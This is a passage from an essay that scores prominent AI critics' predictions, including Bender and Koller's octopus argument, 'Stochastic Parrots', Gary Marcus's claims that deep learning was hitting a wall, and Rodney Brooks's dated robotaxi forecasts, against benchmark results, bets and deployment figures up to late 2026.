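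The bear prompt never became a standard benchmark, so the evidence on newer models is indirect. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 did better than qualified people on many graduate and professional exams. In the Finnish Turing test, judges couldn't reliably tell ChatGPT 5.2 from a person.

On the strict reading, then, the behavioural prediction failed within a year of the trials. Bender didn't accept Branwen's results as a refutation. She wrote in the conference chat that the point was what the octopus's input lacked, not whether it could fool A. Readers could still reasonably take the argument as a forecast. In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, a paper on teaching the debate, Guerzhoy (2024) takes it to mean that harder questions would necessarily expose the octopus, and that the octopus stands for GPT-4 as well as GPT-2.

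In the same chat, Koller did forecast that unrestricted conversation "will eventually expose" a learner that has seen only form, but he gave no date or particular test. *To Dissect an Octopus* points out that this claims only that the system will fail some test, somewhere. When a model passes one test, a defender can always propose a harder one. The essay recalls a 2015 meeting where somebody asked Leora Morgenstern, one of the people behind the Winograd schema contest, what it would mean if a statistical program passed. She answered that the contest would not be "the test we thought it was". Programs later scored above 90%. Her answer may well have been correct for that contest, but a critic who gives it every time a program passes a test is no longer letting any result count against their view.

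Bender and Koller did name in advance one result that could count against them. Engineers had begun to build translation programs that learned from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated sentences. If these programs became as accurate as ones that had learned from translations, they wrote, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. In the next sentence they offered a way to keep that conclusion, which was to infer from such a result that accurate translation does not require understanding.

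### Whether any result could show understanding

They can do this because their thesis about understanding rests on a definition. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) notes that if understanding means linking forms to communicative intents, a system that handles only forms by definition does not understand. So however well such a system did in conversation, its performance could not count against the thesis.

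Bender has since extended the point to AI in general. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) says that "even the most flawless execution of a task" that people associate with intelligence would not make a system intelligent. Bender and Inie may be right about how people ought to use the word "intelligent". But their claim can't be scored, because someone deciding whether to buy or regulate a system can't use it to predict what the system will do.

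Critics of the octopus argument also objected that "understanding" has more than one meaning. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that text is obviously enough for understanding in the sense of knowing how the parts of a language fit together, but obviously not in the sense of being able to act in the world. This distinction seems the most sensible way to settle the matter, because it replaces one unanswerable question with several that researchers can test. It also means Bender and Koller are right that nobody learns to build a catapult from text alone the way a carpenter does, though few of their opponents had denied this.

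### What else models learn from, and what text contains

The chatbots of 2026 differ from the systems that Bender and Koller described. Developers train many of them on images as well as text, pay people to write and rate answers, and connect the models to search engines and other tools. Bender and Koller allowed for much of this in 2020. They wrote that a learner could conceivably pick up some meaning from text combined with photographs, or from conversations marked for whether they had succeeded, and that language models might become important components of a full solution. That expectation has held up well. Because they made these allowances, their original argument doesn't cover most of the products people now use.

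Bender's public statements haven't changed to match. In an interview with the Spanish newspaper El País, *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), she said that language models only manipulate form. Nine months later, in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she explained why the machines sound human and mentioned that companies had hired people to write dialogues and possible answers. But by the standards of her 2020 paper, such material may provide a partial link to meaning, and she would need a further argument to show that the link is too weak to matter.

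Text may also carry more information about the world than step 4 allows. Models represent words and pictures as lists of numbers called embeddings, with similar lists for similar things. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) surveys evidence that a simple linear transformation, roughly a rotation and a stretch, can align the embeddings of a text-only model with those of a vision model. If that is right, the way people write reflects some of the structure of the visible world, and the octopus could have learned that structure from statistical patterns in the messages on the cable. However, researchers usually need some matched words and pictures to find the transformation, and the octopus has none. The evidence suggests that it could pick out a coconut after being shown enough other objects and told their names. This is much more than Bender and Koller thought possible, though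 it falls short of knowing what "coconut" refers to.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) offers evidence for both sides. It repeats, with 21 language models, two experiments in which psychologists asked people to list the properties of various concepts. For abstract words, people mention many sensations, feelings and social situations. The models' answers differ from people's by a large and consistent margin, which supports the critics. The paper also examines Google's Gemma models with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features that a researcher can label. It finds features related to the senses, internal states and social life, so Gemma apparently stores some of this information, though it may not use it as people do.

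An earlier study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), suggests that models could learn human-like concepts of emotion from language alone, but that their knowledge of sensation and movement was poor.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the critics' best answer to evidence from inside the models. People who have seen bears write about bears, so a model can exploit the experience recorded in their text without having any of its own. On this view, features like those in Gemma show only a more elaborate way around the problem of grounding. One testable consequence is that models should do well where people have written plenty of consistent and accurate text, and badly elsewhere. Collins and Thorne reached much the same position through sociology. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) adds formal limits on what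 a learner can get from text, although we can't tell from a limit in principle which practical tasks a model will fail.

### The warnings in "Stochastic Parrots"

Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Shmargaret Shmitchell published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in 2021. Gebru had led Google's AI ethics team, and El País reports that she lost the job because of the paper. A stochastic parrot is a program that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning, so calling a language model one restates the thesis of 2020 and is no easier to score. The paper's practical warnings are easier to score because they could come true whether or not a model understands anything.

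One warning, that energy use and spending would rise, has been borne out, although an opponent in 2021 could have answered that better chips and software would contain both. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* describes GPT-4 as having helped to prompt a multi-billion-dollar investment, and by November 2026 data centres were an election issue in the United States. That month, in an interview with Duran (2026) for *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru described devastating environmental harm from data centres that she thinks aren't really necessary. Whether the results justify the energy and money is a separate question, and Gebru's answer depends on her low opinion of what the data centres produce.

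The paper also warned that models absorb prejudice from web text. This reasoning is sound for any system that imitates what people write online, and El País credits the paper with showing that Google's early models were strongly biased and harmed minorities. It is harder to say how much of this bias remains in a 2026 chatbot, because developers train models further to give acceptable answers. Such training could remove open insults but leave subtler bias, and only tests of each model can show whether it has. Bender and Hanna's later examples don't settle the question, because several of the most serious are wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches, which involve a different technology. The warning was borne out for the models the paper discussed, but that verdict is less certain for their successors.

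Bender and colleagues worried that developers were collecting more training text than anyone could document. Four years later, Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* cited image collections that were too large for anyone to check every picture and turned out to include child sexual abuse material. For language models, secrecy has become at least as big an obstacle as size. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* observed in 2023 that developers no longer generally disclosed how they trained their newest models. Where the text is public, as with a collection called the Pile, outsiders can search it and compare how often a number occurs with how well a model handles it. The prediction that training data would go undocumented has been borne out, but partly because companies chose not to publish, and better documentation methods would not have changed that choice.

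The last warning, that people would mistake fluent text for knowledge, was the most far-sighted, because few people outside research had used a language model in 2021. The reporter Will Oremus recounts in The New Republic's *The Great A.I. Hallucination* that, after ChatGPT appeared, a law professor asked it for a list of lawyers who had sexually harassed someone. The list included a prominent lawyer and cited a Washington Post story about him that didn't exist. The professor was suspicious enough to check, but not everyone would be.

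Models have improved since then, as Collins's referee pointed out, but the "response imperative" that Collins and his colleagues described in 2026 is the same fault. Bender told El Español that links to sources don't solve the problem, because a reader who doesn't click on them can't know whether they support the answer. The warning has proved correct, and it may apply even more to accurate systems, since people who rarely catch a mistake have less reason to look for one.

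### What "The AI Con" claims

Bender and Hanna finished their book in late 2024 and published it in 2025. Hanna had worked with Gebru at Google and now directs research at the institute Gebru founded. Bender and Hanna call AI a marketing term for several kinds of automation that have little in common, including programs that decide who gets a loan, recommend films, match faces, translate speech and write text. They argue that companies apply the label when they want buyers to believe a product can do things that "intrinsically require human judgment, perception, or creativity".

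| Claim | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "AI" is a sales label, not one technology | A fair description of how companies use the word, but it leads to no particular outcome | Not scorable |
| Some tasks intrinsically need human judgment, perception or creativity | Machines produce acceptable work in some such tasks, programming among them | Failed on a strict reading; not scorable if the output doesn't count |
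| Computers are not about to become better than people at everything | They have not done so, though the cover text that makes the claim gives no date | Borne out so far |
| AI will not replace all jobs, including those of doctors, teachers and care workers | People still do all of these jobs | Borne out so far, but hardly anyone expected otherwise by 2026 |
| The tools will turn stable careers into gig work and make services worse | Depends on what happens to both jobs and quality over several years | Open |

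The second claim matters most for judging what the tools can't do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. That is the company's own figure, and people still decide what code to write. But programming involves a good deal of judgment, and a reader of the book would not have expected a machine to write most of the code at a leading software company within two years. Bender and Hanna could reply that the engineers still supplied the judgment, or that flawless work isn't intelligence. Either reply would preserve the claim but make it useless for predicting what machines will do next.

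Bender and her colleagues say that AI tools are poor but still threaten people's jobs, because an employer may buy a bad substitute if it is cheap. This prediction fails if jobs stay as they are, or if machines take over jobs and the service stays good.

Some of the evidence Bender and Hanna have drawn on supports only half of their argument. The notes to Techtonic's *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"* (2025), a radio interview, link to a report on 25,000 workers in which AI users saved about 3% of their time. This supports their doubts about productivity but not their warning about stable careers, because a tool that saves so little time is unlikely to threaten them. The figure also dates from 2025 at the latest, and the tools have changed since then. Bender and Hanna said late 2024 felt like the height of a bubble, but they added that each supposed peak so far had been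 followed by a higher one, and they set no date for a crash.

Bender and Hanna have conceded nothing in their latest statements. On 20 September 2026 Bender (2026) criticised the selling point that AI frees up time for important things, which she thinks devalues the tasks people hand over and is close to the opposite of living in the moment. In November she told El Español that those who say AI will kill everyone and those who say it will solve everything are telling the same story, which she called fiction, that all-powerful machines are inevitable and imminent. This resembles Vinsel's complaint about criti-hype. Later that month, in *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, she and Hanna said American voters had widely rejected AI boosters and new data centres. They also attacked leading Democrats for drawing closer to the industry and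 to "AI safety" campaigners, whom they call grifters.

Bender advises ordinary users to ask someone they know or go to the library, because a model's answers aren't always true or useful and because asking a person creates a connection. Better models would weaken only the first reason.

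## Gary Marcus on the limits of deep learning

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who studied how children learn the rules of language, taught at New York University, and founded a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. He is an allied critic because his doubts come from psychology and computer science and draw little on STS. His predictions that deep learning would level off are more specific than any other prominent critic's, and both sides cite them constantly. Unlike Bender and Koller, who objected to the data language models learn from, Marcus objects to the design of the models themselves.

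### Ten limits and a possible wall

Marcus set out his case in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (January 2018). He listed ten limits of the technique and concluded that reaching AGI would require supplementing it with other methods. MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018) also reported his warning that overselling could bring another AI winter. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, repeats seven of the limits: deep learning needs a great deal of data, transfers little of what it learns to new situations, can't handle hierarchical structure, struggles with open-ended inference, is opaque, makes poor use of prior knowledge and can't tell causation from correlation.

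Marcus bases his explanation on how a neural network learns. During training, an algorithm adjusts the connections between the network's units until each input tends to produce the right output. The network can then handle new inputs that fall between the examples it has seen (interpolation), but it does badly with inputs outside their range (extrapolation). Marcus accepts that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique, but real data are limited.

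He illustrates this with an invented word, "schmister", meaning a sister over 10 but under 21. People who hear the definition once can work out whether a friend has a schmister, because they can reason with something like the variables of algebra. Deep learning in 2018 had no mechanism for learning from a definition and worked best with thousands or millions of examples. Marcus also cites experiments in which small changes made systems perform much worse. One program had learned to play the Atari game Breakout, but it failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height. The average accuracy of sixteen reading-comprehension systems fell from 75% to 36% when Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to the passages.

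The limits Marcus listed were fair descriptions of the systems of the time, not predictions, and he qualified several with "thus far". His forecast was that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". A reader who believed him would have expected progress to slow within a few years and the listed weaknesses to persist until engineers added something new.

Some of the limits Marcus described didn't persist. A chatbot can now use a word that someone has just defined for it, although training the chatbot still takes an enormous amount of text. Marcus expected trouble with clauses inside other clauses, but judges in the Finnish Turing test would probably have spotted a system that lost track of them. His complaint about opacity has lasted better. Researchers can label some of the features inside a network, as they did with Google's Gemma, but that is still far from explaining why the network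 gave a particular answer.

### Puzzles that later models solved

Between 2020 and 2022, Marcus published lists of questions that OpenAI's language models got wrong, first for GPT-2 and then, with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, for GPT-3. In one question for GPT-3, someone with a bad cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking it and dying.

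Marcus and Davis disclosed that they designed these questions to be difficult, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it answered sensibly, without recording how many they dropped. Their list shows that GPT-3 could fail at everyday reasoning, but not how often it did.

In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that later models had mostly fixed the flaws on Marcus's lists, according to Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus*, an index to Alexander's blog. He titled one post *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*. Marcus published a reply, and Alexander conceded that Marcus might be right that people have some kind of intelligence that GPT models lack.

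A new model that answers the listed questions correctly may still have the weakness behind them, since it may have seen the published questions in training. Collins and Thorne made the same point about the glass-door puzzle. But the critic then has to write new questions of the same kind and show that the model still fails them. If each new model can handle the previous list, the lists are useful warnings to buyers about current products but provide very little information about the technology's eventual limits.

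### The 2022 essay

Marcus made his best-known prediction in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus. He disputed the belief that larger models trained on more data would keep getting better. Researchers at OpenAI had found in 2020 that language models followed "scaling laws", meaning their predictions of text improved steadily as developers trained them on more data. Marcus objected that predicting words isn't the same as comprehension. He added that the laws were only observations, like Moore's law for computer chips, and could stop holding.

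He also had evidence from models larger than GPT-3, built by DeepMind and others, that scale had begun to help less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. A Google paper had found that larger models were more fluent but no more trustworthy. In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, where programs played a dungeon game that changes every time, a system built on hand-written rules beat the best deep-learning entry by about three to one. Marcus concluded that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning", and perhaps approaching diminishing returns.

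Gary Marcus wrote in his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" that deep learning may already be running into scaling limits, a more cautious claim than the title. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year and GPT-4 in March 2023.

### What the benchmarks show

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from dozens of benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put GPT-4 at 125.8 in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 at 142.3 in December 2024. By September 2026, OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had reached 167, according to Epoch's page on the model. The best score rose by 16.5 points in the first 21 months and by 24.7 in the next 21. If deep learning had hit a wall in 2022, the second gain should have been much smaller than the first.

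Progress slowed once, during GPT-4's stay at the top of the index, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a record. Anybody who read Marcus's essay during that period had some reason to think he was right, but the rate of improvement then picked up.

An index can mislead because developers train their models with popular benchmarks in mind. It helps to look at tests designed to be hard to prepare for.

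| Test | What it measures | Earlier result | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Working out unfamiliar, game-like puzzles | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| METR's 50% time horizon | Length of task a model completes half the time | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, released March 2023) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, tested March 2026) |

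ARC-AGI is an especially relevant test because its inventor, François Chollet, shared Marcus's doubts. Marcus opened the 2018 paper with Chollet's remark that deep learning had reached diminishing returns in vision and speech. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the first version of the test. People can solve every environment in the third version, but the best AI system scored 0.5% in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that presents the puzzles to every company's model in the same way. It scored 99.9% on the same day with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

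The FrontierMath figures come from *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), on the news site QbitAI, and compare scores on two different sets of problems. The first set had 50 problems. Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set with 43 in this tier. Faulty problems lowered the early score, but they can't account for a rise from 5% to 97.6%.

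METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered some recent values by up to a fifth, and METR says its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Even with generous allowance for these problems, Marcus's prediction was wrong if read strictly, as a claim that progress in deep learning would soon stall.

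### Two meanings of "wall"

Marcus says he never meant that. He told Communications of the ACM that the 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. On this reading, larger models and more data would eventually stop being enough, but progress could continue by other means. He made the narrower claim in a February 2025 headline, listed in Fortune's *Gary Marcus*, that "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI". The World Science Festival, announcing a later conversation with him, said the industry was quietly abandoning the "just scale it" hypothesis.

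The essay supports both readings. Much of it is about scaling laws, and Marcus recommends combining deep learning with other methods, so he clearly didn't think AI as a whole was finished. But he also called deep learning "only a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI would need, which is a much broader criticism than doubting the value of size. The 2018 paper is harder to read as a claim only about scaling, because there he describes deep learning itself as approaching a wall. He told the interviewer that he had coined the phrase about diminishing returns in the 2022 essay, but it also appears in the Chollet remark he printed at the head of the 2018 paper.

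The narrow prediction has done better. The big gains since late 2024 have come partly from a different kind of training, in which developers reward a model for reaching correct answers after writing out its reasoning. Companies would have had less reason to develop this if size alone had kept producing big gains. And no system made merely by enlarging GPT-3 has been generally accepted as AGI.

Yet Marcus deserves less credit under the narrow reading than it seems. Many enthusiasts also expected new training methods, and "scaling alone won't reach AGI" can be defended for as long as people disagree about what AGI is. A sharper claim would be that scaling stopped producing useful gains around 2022. GPT-4 is evidence against that, although OpenAI didn't publish the details outsiders would need to tell how much of its improvement came from size. A proper test would be to train several models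 that differ only in size and amount of data, then compare their truthfulness and reasoning. Companies have probably done something like this, but they rarely report it.

### Whether reasoning and tools vindicate him

Marcus goes further and says that recent progress proves him right. You On AI's online guide *Gary Marcus* quotes his remark that some celebrated systems have "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI" by adding reasoning steps and tools to neural networks. Neurosymbolic AI, the remedy he proposed in 2022, combines neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols.

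For Marcus, manipulating symbols meant representing information in symbols and processing them with operations that work regardless of their content, as algebra does. If *x = y + 2* and *y* is 12, then *x* is 14, and the same procedure works for any other number. A neural network that learned addition from examples might get 12 right and fail on a number it had rarely seen.

A language model with a code interpreter is a hybrid by Marcus's definition, because when it writes a program to multiply two long numbers and then runs it, ordinary software does the arithmetic by rule. Marcus had already classed AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a hybrid because it combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. He deserves credit for saying early that such combinations would work better than networks on their own.

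It is much harder to give Marcus credit for reasoning training. The neural network itself produces the reasoning steps, without a separate rule-following program. Developers improve those steps with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network according to the rewards it earns. In 2018 Marcus counted that method as deep learning when he used the video game Breakout to show how superficial its results were, so he can't reclassify it now that it has begun to succeed.

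Even with code execution, the network does most of what Marcus thought networks couldn't do. It reads the problem, decides that a program would help, writes the program and interprets the result. A commenter in a discussion copied on the site frontpage argued that coding agents (language models that run programs and check the results) are exactly the neurosymbolic systems Marcus asked for, and thought he still objected to them because they have a language model at the core. If that's right, Marcus was correct about combining neural networks with symbolic programs, but wrong to expect the symbolic part to do the thinking.

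The two ARC-AGI-3 scores give a rough idea of how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the software around it. OpenAI's extra software, which is outside the network, produced a large gain, raising Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. But the best score six months earlier was 0.5%, so most of the improvement came without that software. Managing a model's context is also not the kind of algebra that Marcus had in mind. Running the same model on the same problems with and without code execution would be more informative.

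His predictions for 2029 are also hard to test. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a question on a play-money prediction market, lists several, including that "pure" language models will still hallucinate and make stupid errors, while alternative architectures may do better. Leading chatbots already use search engines and run code, so he could say that any reliable system in 2029 wasn't pure. The prediction can hardly fail unless he says in advance which products count.

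### Reliability

Marcus's case is strongest on reliability. In 2022 he was more worried that language models would be unreliable than that they would never produce a good answer. He thought deep learning worked best where "stakes are low and perfect results optional".

Fabricated answers are the clearest example. In 2025 OpenAI reported that o3, then one of its most capable reasoning models, gave false answers to 33% of the questions in an in-house test about people. That was roughly twice the rate of o1, an earlier and weaker model, so more capable systems have not always been more truthful. Researchers at Stanford found in 2024 that legal research tools from established publishers, which had been marketed as a solution to this problem, invented material in between a sixth and a third of their answers. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026)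 describes a review by Damien Charlotin, who found that most vendors had overclaimed about hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

The time horizons in the table are the task lengths at which a model succeeds half the time, a rate that would be intolerable in most jobs. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is necessarily shorter. Even 80% is low for work with many stages. If a job needs five such tasks in a row, and failures are independent, the model finishes it only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time.

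But the 80% horizon is also growing quickly. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that it doubles every 4.2 months, a rate that would make it about seven times longer in a year. This is evidence against the claim that more capable models aren't becoming more dependable, at least on tasks that a computer can score. It is weaker evidence about facts in a biography or cases in a legal brief, where the model may get no signal that it has made something up.

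Marcus was right if he meant that language models would still make serious mistakes several years later. If he meant that they would not become much more reliable without a different architecture, he has been wrong about programming and mathematics, and the evidence on factual answers is more mixed.

### Forecasts with money attached

Unlike most critics, Marcus has been willing to bet on his views. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk's prediction that AGI would arrive by 2029. When Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one person around the end of 2025, Marcus offered another bet. An investor soon offered to raise the stake to $10 million, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*.

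No such system existed by the end of 2025, so Marcus was right and Musk was wrong. But it was a fairly easy prediction. In September 2025, traders on Manifold put the chance of AGI by the end of the year at only 10%.

Marcus also made 25 predictions for 2025. When the economist Tyler Cowen called him "always wrong", he replied in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can't reason* that all of them still seemed on track. This was his own assessment, made before the year ended. He also cited as evidence that GPT-5 had still not been released, but OpenAI released it that August.

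Marcus's December 2024 bet with Miles Brundage is a better test. Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expects rapid progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

Four of the tasks are things an ordinary adult might do:

- follow a new film and explain its plot and characters
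- do the same for a new novel
- write accurate short biographies and obituaries
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours

Two of the tasks, writing legal briefs without invented cases and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, need professional skill. The other four are at the limit of what people can do: writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays, making Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The two men later narrowed the mathematical task to 20 proofs that rely on material already in formal libraries, and the AI has to get all 20 right.

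A panel of judges agreed on by both parties will decide whether each task is feasible at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The systems may need some tailoring to a task, but the parties ruled out using ten completely separate systems. The loser will give money to charity, $2,000 if it is Marcus and $20,000 if it is Brundage. At those stakes, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning (20,000 / 22,000) to break even. Marcus says that readers shouldn't infer his confidence from the odds.

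The scoring favours Marcus because AI can complete at most seven tasks if it fails at the prize-winning books, screenplays and discoveries. A reader commented under the post that these three verge on superintelligence, and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. Forecasters on the site also expected AI to do much of what he had listed. On related questions, they gave a 99% chance that an AI would be able to reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030, and a 90% chance that one would be able to formalise mathematical proofs.

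The bet is open until the end of 2027, and the evidence on individual tasks is mixed. Anthropic's claim that Claude writes most of the company's code suggests that long programs are within reach, though not that they are free of bugs. FrontierMath results show mathematical skill, but the test doesn't include formal translations of other people's proofs. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, which resembles the video-game task, looks promising for Brundage. But Epoch AI reported in July 2026, before Astra came out, that AI systems struggled to learn from repeated attempts at a complex board game.

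A win for Marcus would show that Brundage had been overconfident. It would be only weak evidence that deep learning had hit a wall, because Marcus would win even if AI completed seven of the ten tasks.

### Two thousand claims, graded by machine

*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* summarises a dataset that Dave Goldblatt published in March 2026. Goldblatt used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 claims from the 474 posts Marcus had written on Substack since May 2022, and to grade them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. A further step reconciled the two sets of results. Goldblatt concluded that Marcus was more right than wrong on checkable claims, and that his specific technical criticisms were his best work.

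Answering questions in the discussion on frontpage, Goldblatt said the models graded 57% of 120 claims about hallucination as supported. The models agreed with each other on Marcus's warnings about security flaws, which were among his strongest claims. They graded 41% of 63 claims about a financial bubble as contradicted. The evidence went most heavily against his claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, which he made more often as the contradictions accumulated. This pattern matches the benchmark record and suggests that a single score for Marcus hides the difference between his observations and his predictions.

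The exact percentages are much less reliable. Claude produced the main scores from its own judgement and stored no sources or reasoning for individual verdicts. In a separate check, ChatGPT sorted the claims into 164 themes and compared them with documents from AI companies, which are a poor source for criticism of those companies. No person verified the results. Goldblatt conceded that the dataset doesn't record the evidence for each claim and that language models were judging claims about language models.

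Machine grading is also unstable. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study of fact-checking, asked five leading models to judge 1,000 claims that users had submitted to a fact-checking service. According to *Five frontier LLMs disagree on 67% of 1k real-world fact-check claims*, a discussion of the study, all five agreed on only about a third of the claims. Some disagreements were minor, as when four models rated the claim that all almonds grow in California "false" and one rated it "misleading". But Goldblatt's method depends on such distinctions, because his models had to decide how far the evidence supported each claim.

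A more serious problem is that the dataset mixes Marcus's forecasts, which are what most readers care about, with opinions and plain descriptions. The supported claims include that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand and that Google's chatbot LaMDA wasn't sentient. Hardly anyone would have disputed either claim, yet each raises his score as much as a correct prediction about scaling would.

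The grading came eight months before AI shares fell sharply in November 2026. That month, Marcus wrote in *Marcus on AI* that the bubble might finally have popped, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *'Doesn't answer the big questions'* that the market was still $5 trillion below its peak after a rally. A fall in share prices could change the grades on Marcus's financial claims, but not those on his claims about what deep learning can do.

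The dataset would be more useful if someone kept only the claims about the future, gave each a deadline, and asked people on both sides to grade a sample without knowing who wrote them. Goldblatt's records already include a field for each claim's time horizon, but it was empty in the two examples that a critic quoted in the discussion.

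## Self-driving cars and Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

Marcus put dates on few of his predictions about deep learning. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, published a long table of dated predictions on 1 January 2018, including several about driverless taxis. These are easier to check than claims about whether AI systems understand, because anyone can see whether a taxi has a driver.

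Whether the sceptics seem right about self-driving cars still depends on when one judges them. In January 2024 a Los Angeles Times column, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, described sceptics as "ultimately validated" because the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. The order applied to Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along the road. GM suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it a year later. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, continued operating and by March 2026 was selling 500,000 rides a week, according to Oh in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*.

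### Sceptics who gave no dates

Jack Stilgoe, one of the core critics, argued in a 2018 article in Social Studies of Science that "self-driving" and "autonomous" cars are misnamed. In 2021 he and Chris Tennant used 50 interviews, many with developers, to describe what such cars depend on, including software, the behaviour of other road users, and the physical and social infrastructure of driving. Some developers hoped that more data would overcome these dependencies. Others expected to solve the problem one place at a time, or to simplify the places.

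Stilgoe and Tennant gave no dates, but their account implied that driverless services would start in a few carefully chosen areas, spread slowly from one to the next, and still need people whom passengers never see. This describes what happened fairly well. The more cautious developers had told them roughly the same thing, so the industry deserves part of the credit.

The historian Peter Norton was more dismissive. His 2021 book *Autonorama* traced the promise of effortless driving back to Futurama, General Motors' exhibit at the 1939 World's Fair, and argued that the industry had renewed it about once a generation to keep people dependent on cars. Read strictly, this implies that the latest promise would also come to nothing, which is wrong, since people now hail driverless cars every day. A more generous reading is that driverless cars wouldn't solve the problems that cars cause.

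Some evidence supports the generous reading. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses figures from the state's transport regulator and finds that 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California between July and September 2026 had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Ordinary taxis also run empty between fares, so this doesn't prove that robotaxis make traffic worse, but cities have little reason yet to expect them to reduce it.

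Lee Vinsel wrote a history of car regulation, but his criticism of driverless-car hype includes no dated prediction to score. He also complained about scholars who study the ethics of technologies that barely exist. That complaint fits the philosophers who spent years discussing whom a driverless car should hit if it had to hit somebody, a version of the "trolley problem". Brooks had a similar doubt, and predicted that no car would use a built-in answer to that problem in a real accident before 2050.

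### Three kinds of date

In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) started from the observation that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. ArcaMax quotes him as saying that having ideas is easy, making them real is hard, and deploying them at scale "is even harder". He chose cars, AI and space travel because he saw "an immense amount of hype" about all three, as Brooks (2021) recalled in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*. He promised to grade himself every January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday.

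His predictions take three forms. "No earlier than 2028" means the event will not happen before that year, "by 2031" means it will have happened by then, and "not in my lifetime" means it will not happen before 2050. As the years pass, he marks each date as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

Four of his predictions trace the spread of driverless taxis:

- a service in one major US city, with fixed pick-up and drop-off points and limits on weather and time of day, no earlier than 2021
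- such services in ten major US cities, over larger areas, with cars that people also drive at other times, no earlier than 2025
- such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, no earlier than 2028
- a service in one major US city that lets passengers choose where to get in and out, even if only within a limited area, no earlier than 2032

Brooks pictured self-driving taxis running between marked stops, and thought they could reach fifty cities before any company offered door-to-door rides in one. Waymo instead offered something close to door-to-door service in a few cities and then expanded to others. Brooks also expected people to use the same vehicles as ordinary cars for part of the day, which Waymo's customers can't do.

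### Waymo's cities and rides

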